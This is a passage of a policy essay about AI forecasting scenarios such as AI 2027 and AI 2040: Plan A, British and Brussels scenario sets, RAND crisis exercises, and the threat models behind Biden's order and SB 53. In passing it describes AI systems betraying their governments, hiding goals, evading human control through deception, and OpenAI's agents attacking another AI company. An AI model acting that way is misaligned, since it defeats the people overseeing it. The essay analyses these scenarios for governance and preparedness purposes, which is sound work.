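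Richard Ngo, a researcher who advised on the team's next scenario, thinks it is a mistake to talk about a race, because a race has a winner and a country that loses control of its AI has won nothing. In *AI 2027*, China's AI betrays China in both endings, which supports his point. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wrote about the race because policymakers already thought in those terms, and it wanted to start from there and show them a way out. He added that Ngo may be right.

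### The argument over the date

Many readers remembered the year in the title better than the plot. When the scenario came out, its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving, were later by then, although Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the team began drafting.

The mode and median of a forecast can differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 12 per cent to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50 per cent.

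AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of two writers' median forecasts for when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually every mental task. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that the team announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
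|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The team complained that some of them had compared its old most likely year with its new median, which exaggerated the change, and had presented Lifland's figures as Kokotajlo's. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* did say that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected it to take longer. The team was partly to blame for the confusion because it had not displayed its medians prominently and had put a year in the title. Outside critics also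 found faults in its forecasting model, and the team corrected some of them.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out, drew a much larger conclusion in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around an idea with no sound analysis behind it. He also reported, in his own paraphrase, that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, had noticed the new date and was angry at having been misled.

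If Marcus is right, *AI 2027* influenced policy more than any other document of its kind, but he names no decision that the White House made because of it. His evidence is that the administration's talking points resembled the essay's, and that officials seemed to take their cues from podcasts that had promoted it. Krishnan's annoyance, if Marcus describes it fairly, suggests that Krishnan had believed the date, but it doesn't show that he would have given different advice if the date had been later.

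The word "postponed" also fit less well by April 2026. AI coding tools had improved faster than the team expected, and Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The team calculated that real events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. In the scenario, the Chinese government decides to merge the country's AI projects and join the race in earnest. That had not happened, and it seems to be the part that readers like Vance found most worrying.

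### Which decisions depend on the date?

A government that cancelled its preparations in November because the danger seemed five years off might have wanted to restart them by spring. How much this matters depends on how long the preparations take.

Suppose a funder can pay for either a two-year safety project with a benefit of 10 or a six-year project with a benefit of 30, and either is useless if superhuman AI arrives before it is finished. If the short project has a 70 per cent chance of finishing in time and the long one has a 20 per cent chance, their expected benefits are 7 and 6, so the short project is better. If the chances are 90 and 50 per cent, the expected benefits are 9 and 15, so the long project is better. A shift of two or three years in the forecast could easily reverse the choice.

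Expecting superhuman AI in 2028 rather than 2031 would not change the case for requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, because that rule imposes little burden and is useful whenever superhuman AI arrives. It also would not change the case for work that takes two years and would be needed on either date, except that starting late would be more dangerous.

The expected arrival date of superhuman AI affects arguments as well as budgets. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expected a later date than the scenario's. In *My response to AI 2027* (vitalik.eth, 2025), he acknowledged more plainly than most participants in the debate that his case becomes more compelling the later superhuman AI arrives.

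For a decision about pausing, the speed of change after AI automates coding may matter more than the year that automation happens. Lifland's median for the time from that point to superintelligence is two years, but he gives a one-in-five chance that it takes ten or more. A government with ten years could watch what happened and adjust, but one with a single year, as in the story, would need to have made most of its preparations beforehand. The team considers this interval at least as important to forecast as the starting date, although it gets far less attention.

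### Testing a plan by writing it out

*AI 2027* left Vance's question about a joint pause for its readers to answer. In October 2025 the team announced that it would use its next scenario to recommend what the American government should do. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the method, arguing that anyone with a proposal for handling advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At every step, the writer should ask what happens next and whether each person or country is still acting in its own interests.

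The team expects many proposals to fail this test. Someone who wants to retrain workers whose jobs AI has taken must say which jobs will be left once AI can also do the ones they retrained for, and someone who wants to beat China must say what America would do with its lead. The essay quotes the blogger Gwern, who imagines America a year ahead and asks, "Then what?" America could sabotage China's programme, offer to share the technology, or enjoy its economic growth until China caught up.

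A weaker example concerns liability, meaning laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. The team imagines such a law in the world of *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain must decide whether to shut down a suspect AI with a Chinese rival two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision. But the team concedes that liability might work well if the main danger were criminals misusing AI, because courts would still exist to punish a careless company. The threat model a writer starts with therefore largely determines which policy looks best.

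In the essay, the team admits several other drawbacks of writing scenarios. A story does not show which details its writer is confident about, so readers can waste time on trivial ones. Busy officials may not finish it. Writing everything out can raise the writer's confidence without improving the plan, and may fix attention on a single future that is still unlikely. The team's answer to that last problem is to write many scenarios and prefer policies that work in most of them, which amounts to a stress test. The team also says that surviving scrutiny is only a minimum standard, because scrutiny can rule out a bad plan without proving that a plan that survives it should be adopted.

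The best evidence for the method is the team's report that working on the new scenario changed its own real-world policy priorities. In a draft, America and China agreed to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The team then noticed that neither country could trust such an agreement without a way to check how the other was using its computers, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme, earlier in the story, to develop that technology.

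Putting the events in order revealed a deadline. Suppose the two governments might want a pause in 2029, and the technology they would need to check on each other takes two years to develop. Somebody has to start work on it by 2027, when neither government has agreed to anything. This can be worth doing even if a deal is unlikely. Suppose the technology costs 10 and a joint pause would prevent a loss of 1,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the governments would agree to a pause if they could check on each other, the expected benefit is 50.

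This is instrumental use, although the priorities that changed were the analysts' own. It is also their own account, published in an essay recommending the method. An arms control specialist would probably have told them at the outset that a treaty needs verification. Still, the account is more specific than most claims about the influence of scenarios, because it describes what the team wanted before, what it noticed, and what it wanted afterwards.

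### Plan A

The finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. It begins much like the earlier one, but the American government makes good choices while every other country, including China, pursues its own interests. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it but chose not to be listed as a co-author, describes it at length in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The deal at its centre is meant to work even if both sides would cheat given the chance. America and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The team estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of the chips this way. The chips go into licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries can visit. Centres that answer customers'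 questions keep about as much privacy as they have now, but those that train new AI systems must publish what they do.

The missing 1.5 per cent partly determines how long the delay can last. The team calculates that a country using only its hidden chips would need more than a decade to build a decisive advantage. The delay is also limited because treaties tend to break down and better methods will eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary equipment. The plan therefore lets AI progress through the 2030s, pauses it at about the level of the most gifted humans, and uses those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe by 2040.

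If the deal collapsed, the chips built in the meantime would make a new race even faster. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. The plan therefore gives each country a switch that can destroy the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, America might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them.

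The scenario also sets out the alternatives in order of speed. Plan D is to race, Plan C is to use up a small lead on safety work, Plan B is to slow China down by force or sabotage, and Plan S is to shut everything down. In August Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent. He made these changes because of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, not because of the publication of his own plan.

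### The objections

People who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon have an easy reason to reject the plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi disagrees with them but says they should openly oppose it, because it imposes large burdens to prevent something they do not expect. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), the economics writer James Pethokoukis doubts the economic argument even if the technology arrives, so he questions the policies built on it. More detail about inspections could not change these readers' choice.

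*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* takes the premise seriously and makes the most damaging criticism, which is that the plan explains how each country could destroy the other's computers but not how they would settle a disagreement before doing so. In the scenario's own example, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning after its release, American regulators think it should be banned, and the two presidents shout at each other until they compromise, which is the kind of negotiation governments usually sign treaties to avoid.

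The critic adds that nuclear deterrence worked partly because radar could show whether missiles were coming. No instrument could show that a rival's AI was about to become dangerous, so a panel of experts would have to judge, and they might disagree. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might also pull the switch just to weaken the other. A member of the team replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited critics to design a better one. That is a fair defense of the plan over racing, but it doesn't explain why a cautious government would sign.

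China might not want the deal anyway. AI 2027 assumes that China would want it because it would be falling behind. The critic puts America's lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, so its leaders may not think they are losing. The reply was that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want a deal. This is true, but both countries would have to want one at the same time.

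Krier also fears that if most of the economy runs on AI and inspectors can tap into the data centres, governments could read almost anything. Under the plan, only a small share of the world's computing power is guaranteed to keep no record of customers' requests. The team replied that the plan would still work with stronger privacy guarantees, and that most of the alternatives would concentrate power even more. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also rejects his complaint that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error.

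Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that the plan would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and continue anyway. But he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down.

Another complaint is that readers cannot easily tell the plan's predictions from its hopes. Ngo calls this "selective optimism". This is a practical problem for officials, who need to know which events the government must bring about and which would happen anyway. The team published a supplement to separate the predictions from the hopes, but many officials will read the story at most.

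Kokotajlo himself regrets that, in the scenario, nothing important is done beyond some modest laws until America and China reach their deal. He told Lawfare that he now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal with China more likely. So after a year of scrutiny, the scenario still contained something close to Vance's assumption that America can do little until China agrees.

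### From the scenario to the Senate

Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In his five-minute statement, which he later published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent and used the attack by OpenAI's agents as his main example. He did not mention *AI 2027* or Plan A by name.

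He made two requests, and neither depended on China. He asked for far more transparency, because outside investigators had been allowed to examine only one of several incidents. He also asked companies to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10 per cent. By his rule of thumb, a fivefold cut would roughly halve the speed of research.

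He also told the senators how to check whether companies were slowing down. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had agreed that the industry should pace itself. If they meant it, he said, the trend towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would slow, and so far it had not.

As far as is publicly known, no bill, budget or international agreement has adopted Plan A's central measures, which are published research, joint tracking of chips, and data centres that a rival can disable. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government in a letter to make a coordinated slowdown possible, which Kokotajlo found very encouraging. The letter came after the plan, but there is no evidence that the plan prompted it.

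The scenario's clearest practical connection is to a much smaller decision, Alexander's recommendation of grants to organisations developing technology for inspecting data centres. He writes in *Introducing Plan A* that he recommended the grants recently and that the technology could be ready in one or two years. He does not say whether the scenario led him to do so, but the team found that this technology was missing when it tried to describe a pause in detail.

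The scenarios may also have influenced policy by making their writers better known. In an online discussion of Plan A, Toby Tremlett guessed that politicians' staff read such documents, and that Bernie Sanders would have been less likely to interview Kokotajlo without *AI 2027*. The same may be true of the Senate's invitation. Alexander hopes for a larger effect later. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that it then favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. This is more specific than most hopes of shaping how people think, because it specifies when officials would act and which plan they would use. It will be proved wrong if a crisis comes and they use a different plan or none.

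## Scenarios and exercises built for governments

Alexander's hope for Plan A depends on a crisis like the one in the story. Governments cannot count on that, so they usually commission scenarios in sets, which let a department try out a policy in each imagined future. Researchers also run exercises in which officials have two hours to respond to an invented emergency. Both methods are meant to help people make decisions, so it is fair to ask what decisions they have changed.

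### How a stress test can change a choice

Suppose a ministry is deciding how much of the electricity grid AI should run. Policy A gives AI as much control as possible. Policy B also relies on AI but keeps manual backups and trained staff. Policy C leaves people in charge of everything important. Officials score each policy in three futures: AI progress slows, continues at its present pace, or moves beyond human control. The scores are invented, and higher is better. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is the gap between a policy's score and the best score in that future.

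| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Runaway progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 6 (0) | −20 (24) | 24 |
| B | 6 (4) | 6 (0) | 2 (2) | 4 |
| C | 2 (8) | 5 (1) | 4 (0) | 8 |

A cautious ministry picks B, the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If officials leave out the runaway future, A wins because it has no regret in the futures that remain. If they leave out the slow future instead, C wins because its largest regret is 1 and B's is 2. Scenarios matter to the decision when they include a future that changes which policy wins, as these do. If one policy came out ahead in every future, the ministry could have chosen it without the scenarios.

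The method's drawback is that it ignores how likely each future is. Suppose that, without runaway progress, slow and continued progress are equally likely. A then averages 8 across those two futures and B averages 6, so B has the better expected score only if the chance of runaway progress is above about 8 per cent. A ministry that puts the chance at 1 per cent would do better on average with A, but B still comes out ahead in the regret table. That may be acceptable to people who cannot agree on a probability, as with p(doom). But deciding which futures are plausible enough to include still requires a rough judgement of probability.

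### Britain's five futures

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, quickly wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. GO-Science published them in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*. The team consulted more than 70 experts and picked five factors that were important and very uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Two extremes for each factor gave 32 possible combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

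GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) keeps the earlier method but presents five new scenarios and adds job losses as a sixth factor. AI progress slows in two of them and continues in another two. In the fifth, Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at almost all mental work from 2029, has hidden goals and controls critical systems.

The experts chose the five scenarios for variety, so the set is not a representative sample of what might happen. A policy that works in four of the five does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of working.

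GO-Science gives no likelihoods, which it says are outside the scope of the work. It overstates its case when it argues that nobody can resolve the uncertainty by collecting more data or calculating probabilities if even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The same report cites METR's measurements, which show that the software tasks AI can complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Data of this kind was one reason for rewriting the scenarios. A better reason for leaving out likelihoods is that a department might see "5 per cent" beside Take-Off and skip it. But a department that can afford only one kind of preparation still needs some idea of the odds, as the ministry did when choosing between A and B.

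The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new about AI. This is sensible for a stress test, because officials cannot tell what a policy would add to a scenario that already includes it. It also makes the scenarios gloomier than anyone should expect the future to be. In 2023 the team deliberately left out largely benign scenarios. The 2026 set adds Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and allies agree on safety standards, to balance risks and opportunities. One of the headline findings in 2026 is that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention", but the lack of intervention was an assumption of the scenarios.

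The five scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will also be more widely used. GO-Science acknowledges that laws, costs or public distrust could limit the use of very capable AI, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. None of the scenarios fully explores very capable AI with limited use, so a department that wanted such a scenario for unemployment planning would have to write it.

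### Has any department changed a policy?

In her foreword to the 2026 report, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes that departments across government have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies. The report describes one named use, by the Department of Health and Social Care.

That department assumed that AI would become highly capable. It dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows, extended the other three further into the future, and asked what each would mean for patients, staff, fairness, and the health and care systems. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to refine the scenarios. The stated purpose was to stress-test current strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. But the only product the case study describes is a better set of scenarios. It does not name a strategy that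 failed the test or an action that the department took as a result.

The case also does not support McLean's claim about the earlier set. The three scenarios the department adapted belong to the 2026 set, and Augmented Growth had no counterpart in 2023, so the department must have worked from the new scenarios before their publication.

Dropping the futures with slow AI progress may have affected the department's conclusions. In the grid example, leaving out slow progress moved the cautious choice from B to C. The department reasoned that the important question for health care was now how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI, rather than whether it would exist. That is defensible, but a hospital plan that works in all three remaining futures could still waste a lot of money if AI progress is slow.

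Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a report for civil servants, lists the steps departments should follow but does not name a policy that any of them has changed. Changes may have gone unreported, since officials seldom publish their advice to ministers. Conceptual use is more likely, because officials from thirteen departments and other government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to the workshops for the 2026 set and so have at least spent time thinking about these futures.

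The 2023 exercise identified three "low regret" areas for policy: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills, and cooperating more with other countries. Few officials would have opposed any of these beforehand. A single example would be much stronger evidence that the exercise changed decisions if it gave a department's original policy, the scenario in which that policy failed, and what the department did instead.

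### From five futures to twenty proposals

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, ran the stress test itself and published the policies that passed. To build its scenarios, CFG started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised its drafts with comments from a group of 20 experts. It considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided not to.

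CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five futures, each with two endings:

- Plateau: progress slows, and AI settles into useful but narrow jobs.
- Big AI: a few companies dominate.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete for strategic advantage.
- Diplomacy: a serious incident pushes governments to cooperate.
- Takeoff: AI automates its own development.

The most questionable cut was a future in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG says it left this out "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse were more relevant to policy. Anyone who uses the set to test a ban on such models will therefore miss the scenario in which the ban does the most harm. In one of the Plateau endings, open models do spread without disaster, but AI progress has stalled by then. The omission could make a ban look safer than it is,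 much as leaving out the runaway future made policy A look better than it was.

For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators assessed more than forty policies for Europe. They judged how urgent each policy was, how hard it would be to pass and carry out, and how well it would perform in the five futures. They also said how confident they were in recommending it and picked their ten favourites. The centre kept twenty policies that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to the evaluators' confidence and favourites. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious drawbacks to it in particular futures.

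Six of the twenty are marked as very urgent. They are to unify Europe's capital markets, pay government AI experts nearly as much as industry does, speed up permits for data centres in special zones, use AI to defend critical infrastructure from hackers, make models harder to misuse, and fund basic research on AI safety.

CFG offers the twenty proposals as suggestions, and its account of how it chose them gives no sign that any government has adopted one. Even if one did, it would be hard to tell whether the scenarios were the reason. For example, the capital markets proposal is to complete the Savings and Investment Union, which is already on the European Union's agenda and which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had called for in his report on competitiveness. If the EU completes it, the result would be better credited to Draghi than to the AI scenarios.

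The futures do not seem to have changed the verdict on that proposal either. CFG rates it as critical in Big AI and Arms Race, essential in Takeoff, important in Diplomacy, and valuable though less urgent in Plateau. An official could use those ratings to decide how soon to act. The options that the centre rejected would be more revealing, because some of them may have looked attractive until the centre tested them against Arms Race, but the executive summary lists only the proposals it kept.

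The evaluators scored the options individually, but CFG tells governments not to pick and choose because the measures depend on one another. A jointly run European AI laboratory, for example, would need the computing power from the special zones. If CFG is right, a measure that scored well could achieve little when a government adopts it alone, and the scores do not show how well the whole package would work.

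The resemblance between the British and Brussels scenarios is weak evidence that either team has found the right futures, because the two projects were not fully independent. CFG had chosen its method before the British report appeared, and says the report further validated the choice, but at least two experts, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised on both sets of scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among those who commented on the Brussels drafts.

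### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, which has long advised the US government, runs exercises in which participants have to make decisions. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a series on information warfare that it ran six times in the first half of 1995, using the "Day After" method it had already used to study the spread of nuclear weapons.

In the AI version, ten to sixteen people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Many play senior officials on the committee that advises the president on national security. An expert briefs them, they discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and they recommend a response. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. Girven, who works on the project, reported in October 2025 that RAND had run 52 of these sessions using nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now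 puts the number in the hundreds.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, although definitions differ. In *Infinite Potential*, a report in RAND's series on the exercises, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that the project concentrates on emergencies because they expect American AGI policy to develop mainly in response to crises. They think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to settle most policy in advance. The exercises are therefore meant to identify which questions to answer, abilities to build and plans to write before a crisis.

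*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of an exercise with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI had merely made an existing threat worse or changed it completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. Their recommendations depended on these judgements. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, but also better intelligence and ways to track the spread of the weapons.

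It is hard to know how much the AI in the story influenced that priority. Early warning also helps against natural pandemics and ordinary laboratory accidents, so participants might have asked for it after any exercise about a virus. RAND could test this by giving some groups the same pandemic with a natural cause. If those groups gave early warning the same priority, that would mean the AI threat model had not affected the choice.

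The exercise about China is more informative. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Participants often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They lacked a way to check whether either country's claims were true, and they wanted to know whether getting AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage.

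Participants given the same briefing still recommended opposing policies. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Readers of *AI 2027* split in much the same way. The exercise identified information that could change what people recommended, though it did not settle the argument. A government team able to judge a company's claim within days would be useful to both camps, especially as those who expected a lasting advantage were ready to bypass normal procedures.

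A third scenario shows even more clearly why information can matter. In four runs described by Smith and colleagues, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. If China was responsible, participants wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped control, they wanted China's help locking down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard, so they gave high priority to finding out quickly who was behind an attack.

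They also looked for "no-regret" responses, those worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences and isolating suspect data centres. Some of these could still be regretted. Cutting off a data centre that turns out to be healthy could harm the hospitals and businesses that depend on it, and participants worried about the wider harm from emergency measures.

One of their most practical findings was the lack of a list showing which vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect first. They had to fall back on the government's broad categories of critical sectors. An agency could draw up a better list now, and its staff would not need to believe in rogue AI to see why it would be useful.

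### Did anything follow in government?

RAND's summaries of the virus and China exercises recommend abilities that the government should develop, but do not name an agency that has developed one because of the exercises. It may be too early to expect much, since Girven wrote in 2025 that practical recommendations would come after RAND had compared results across scenarios. RAND also started the project itself. Smith and colleagues report that RAND paid for their work from its own income and donations, so no agency had commissioned it with a particular decision in mind.

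Canada's government was more closely involved in an exercise in spring 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but it describes its findings as preliminary and intended to lead to more detailed scenario planning. The Privy Council Office's involvement makes the findings more likely to reach someone with authority, though further planning would not in itself change policy.

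### What people choose when nothing is at stake

Participants in an exercise can recommend expensive or dangerous actions without facing the consequences. Nobody in the China exercise had to find the money for AI companies or explain to voters why a power station was being built near their homes. A two-hour discussion cannot show whether a real official would be more timid or would take a bigger gamble because real lives were at risk.

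The participants may also differ from the people who would decide in a real crisis. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the Los Angeles exercises, and in one run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues wanted a broad mix because nobody knows what expertise an AGI crisis will require. Such a mix is useful for collecting ideas, but it makes the exercises a poor predictor of what a president's advisers would do.

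The organisers also write the options, and adding one can change the choice even if nobody picks it. Suppose they add policy D to the grid example, which bans AI from the grid and builds a separate emergency network. It scores −10 with slow progress, 0 with continued progress and 12 with runaway progress. Its largest regret is 20, so a cautious ministry would reject it. But D raises the best score in the runaway future from 4 to 12, which raises B's largest regret from 4 to 10 while C's stays at 8, so the cautious choice changes from B to C. RAND's participants do not calculate regret, but they too judge each option partly by comparing it with the others offered.

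RAND adjusted the scenario and the options between runs of the Los Angeles exercise to sharpen the discussion, so the four runs are not repeated measurements of the same thing. Its analysts also decide afterwards which issues mattered most, and include abilities that the discussion only implied. Even if every group prioritized the same measure, that would show what people tend to say after a particular briefing, not that the measure works.

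Other games have similar problems. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on four years and 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, to conclude that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. Those lessons may be correct, but the evidence comes from the people who ran the sessions, and players of any game learn partly what its rules reward. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe where they believe the game succeeded in showing players how complex AI governance is, which is a claim about conceptual use.

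Smith and colleagues suggest that participants in future runs might have some of the abilities that earlier groups lacked, such as a quick way to trace a cyberattack. RAND could run a better test by giving that ability to half of the groups at random and comparing their recommendations with those of the other half. If the recommendations did not differ, the government might do better to spend its money elsewhere.

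Even that would only measure choices made during the exercise. As with written scenarios, organisers would have to follow up with the officials later to learn about their choices in government, and they rarely publish such follow-ups. RAND could begin by asking the officials among the 119 participants in its virus exercise whether they have since argued for more money for early warning.

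## What moved lawmakers: threat models, incidents and insiders

RAND could at least ask the officials in its exercises what they did afterwards. Too many people shape a law for researchers to ask them all, and few could say accurately what changed their minds. Researchers who want to show that a threat model led to a law have to combine several kinds of evidence, most of them weaker than they look.

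An analysis published after a bill was drafted cannot have caused it. Earlier publication is almost never enough to show influence, because people have been publishing warnings about AI for years, and any AI law will closely follow some of them. A citation in the bill shows that the drafters knew of an analysis, but they may have added it to justify a rule they already wanted (symbolic use). Officials can also say what persuaded them, though they have reasons to name causes that voters will respect.

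A match between the details of a law and a threat model is usually better evidence of influence than timing. Suppose drafters who relied on the threat model would write a particular unusual rule half the time, and other drafters one time in twenty. A reader who put the chance that the drafters had relied on the model at 25 per cent should raise it to about 77 per cent on finding the rule. Now suppose 95 per cent of the laws a warning influenced come soon after it, but so do 90 per cent of the laws it did not influence. The timing would raise the same reader's estimate only to 26 per cent.

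Even when a rule closely matches a threat model, it may have had other causes. Someone else may have had the same idea, or an accident or an election may have made the rule inevitable.

### The executive order of October 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They also had to report how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

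A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of training data). Training a general model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10²⁶ calculations. Training a biological model with 10 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens would reach the separate limit for biological models.

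That lower limit is the best evidence that a threat model shaped the order. Drafters thinking only of a novice with a chatbot would have had no reason to include it, because chatbots learn mainly from ordinary text. It makes sense if they were worried that a smaller, specialised model could help skilled people design a pathogen. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, had published a paper that June distinguishing the two dangers. The order gives no source for the limit, so it is unclear whether the drafters had read Sandbrink or reached the same view another way.

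Other parts of the order match the warnings about chatbots. Researchers at MIT reported in June 2023 that chatbots had suggested four viruses that could cause a pandemic to students with no scientific training within an hour. In July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered AI that made it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons, as well as AI capable of powerful hacking or of evading human control through deception. Agencies also had to arrange screening of synthetic DNA purchases, but this is a weaker match because biosecurity specialists had wanted such screening long before chatbots existed.

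Officials named other influences. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), the order built on voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies had made. Bruce Reed, then the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and found more to worry about. The film may have held the president's attention as much as any research did, but it cannot have been the source of the order's separate limit for models trained on DNA.

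The order didn't require companies to act on what they reported. A company could report an alarming test result to the government and still release the model.

Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now lists it as defunct. Six months later his administration published its AI Action Plan, which the law firm Akin Gump describes in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The plan kept screening of synthetic DNA and called for tests of whether leading models could help with weapons or hacking. These officials had no wish to continue Biden's policy and could easily have dropped the biological threat model along with the order, so their decision to keep it is better evidence of the threat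 model's influence than anything in the order.

### Laws that make companies write things down

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, copies the 10²⁶ figure from Biden's order. Companies that train models above it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This comes close to turning the companies' own frontier safety frameworks into law. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also specifies how the harm would happen: through expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, through cyberattacks or serious crimes that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, or through a system evading its developer's control.

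These are threat models in outline, and they closely match Biden's three dangers. The citation test gives a similar result, because the law's opening findings refer to a report on frontier AI by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

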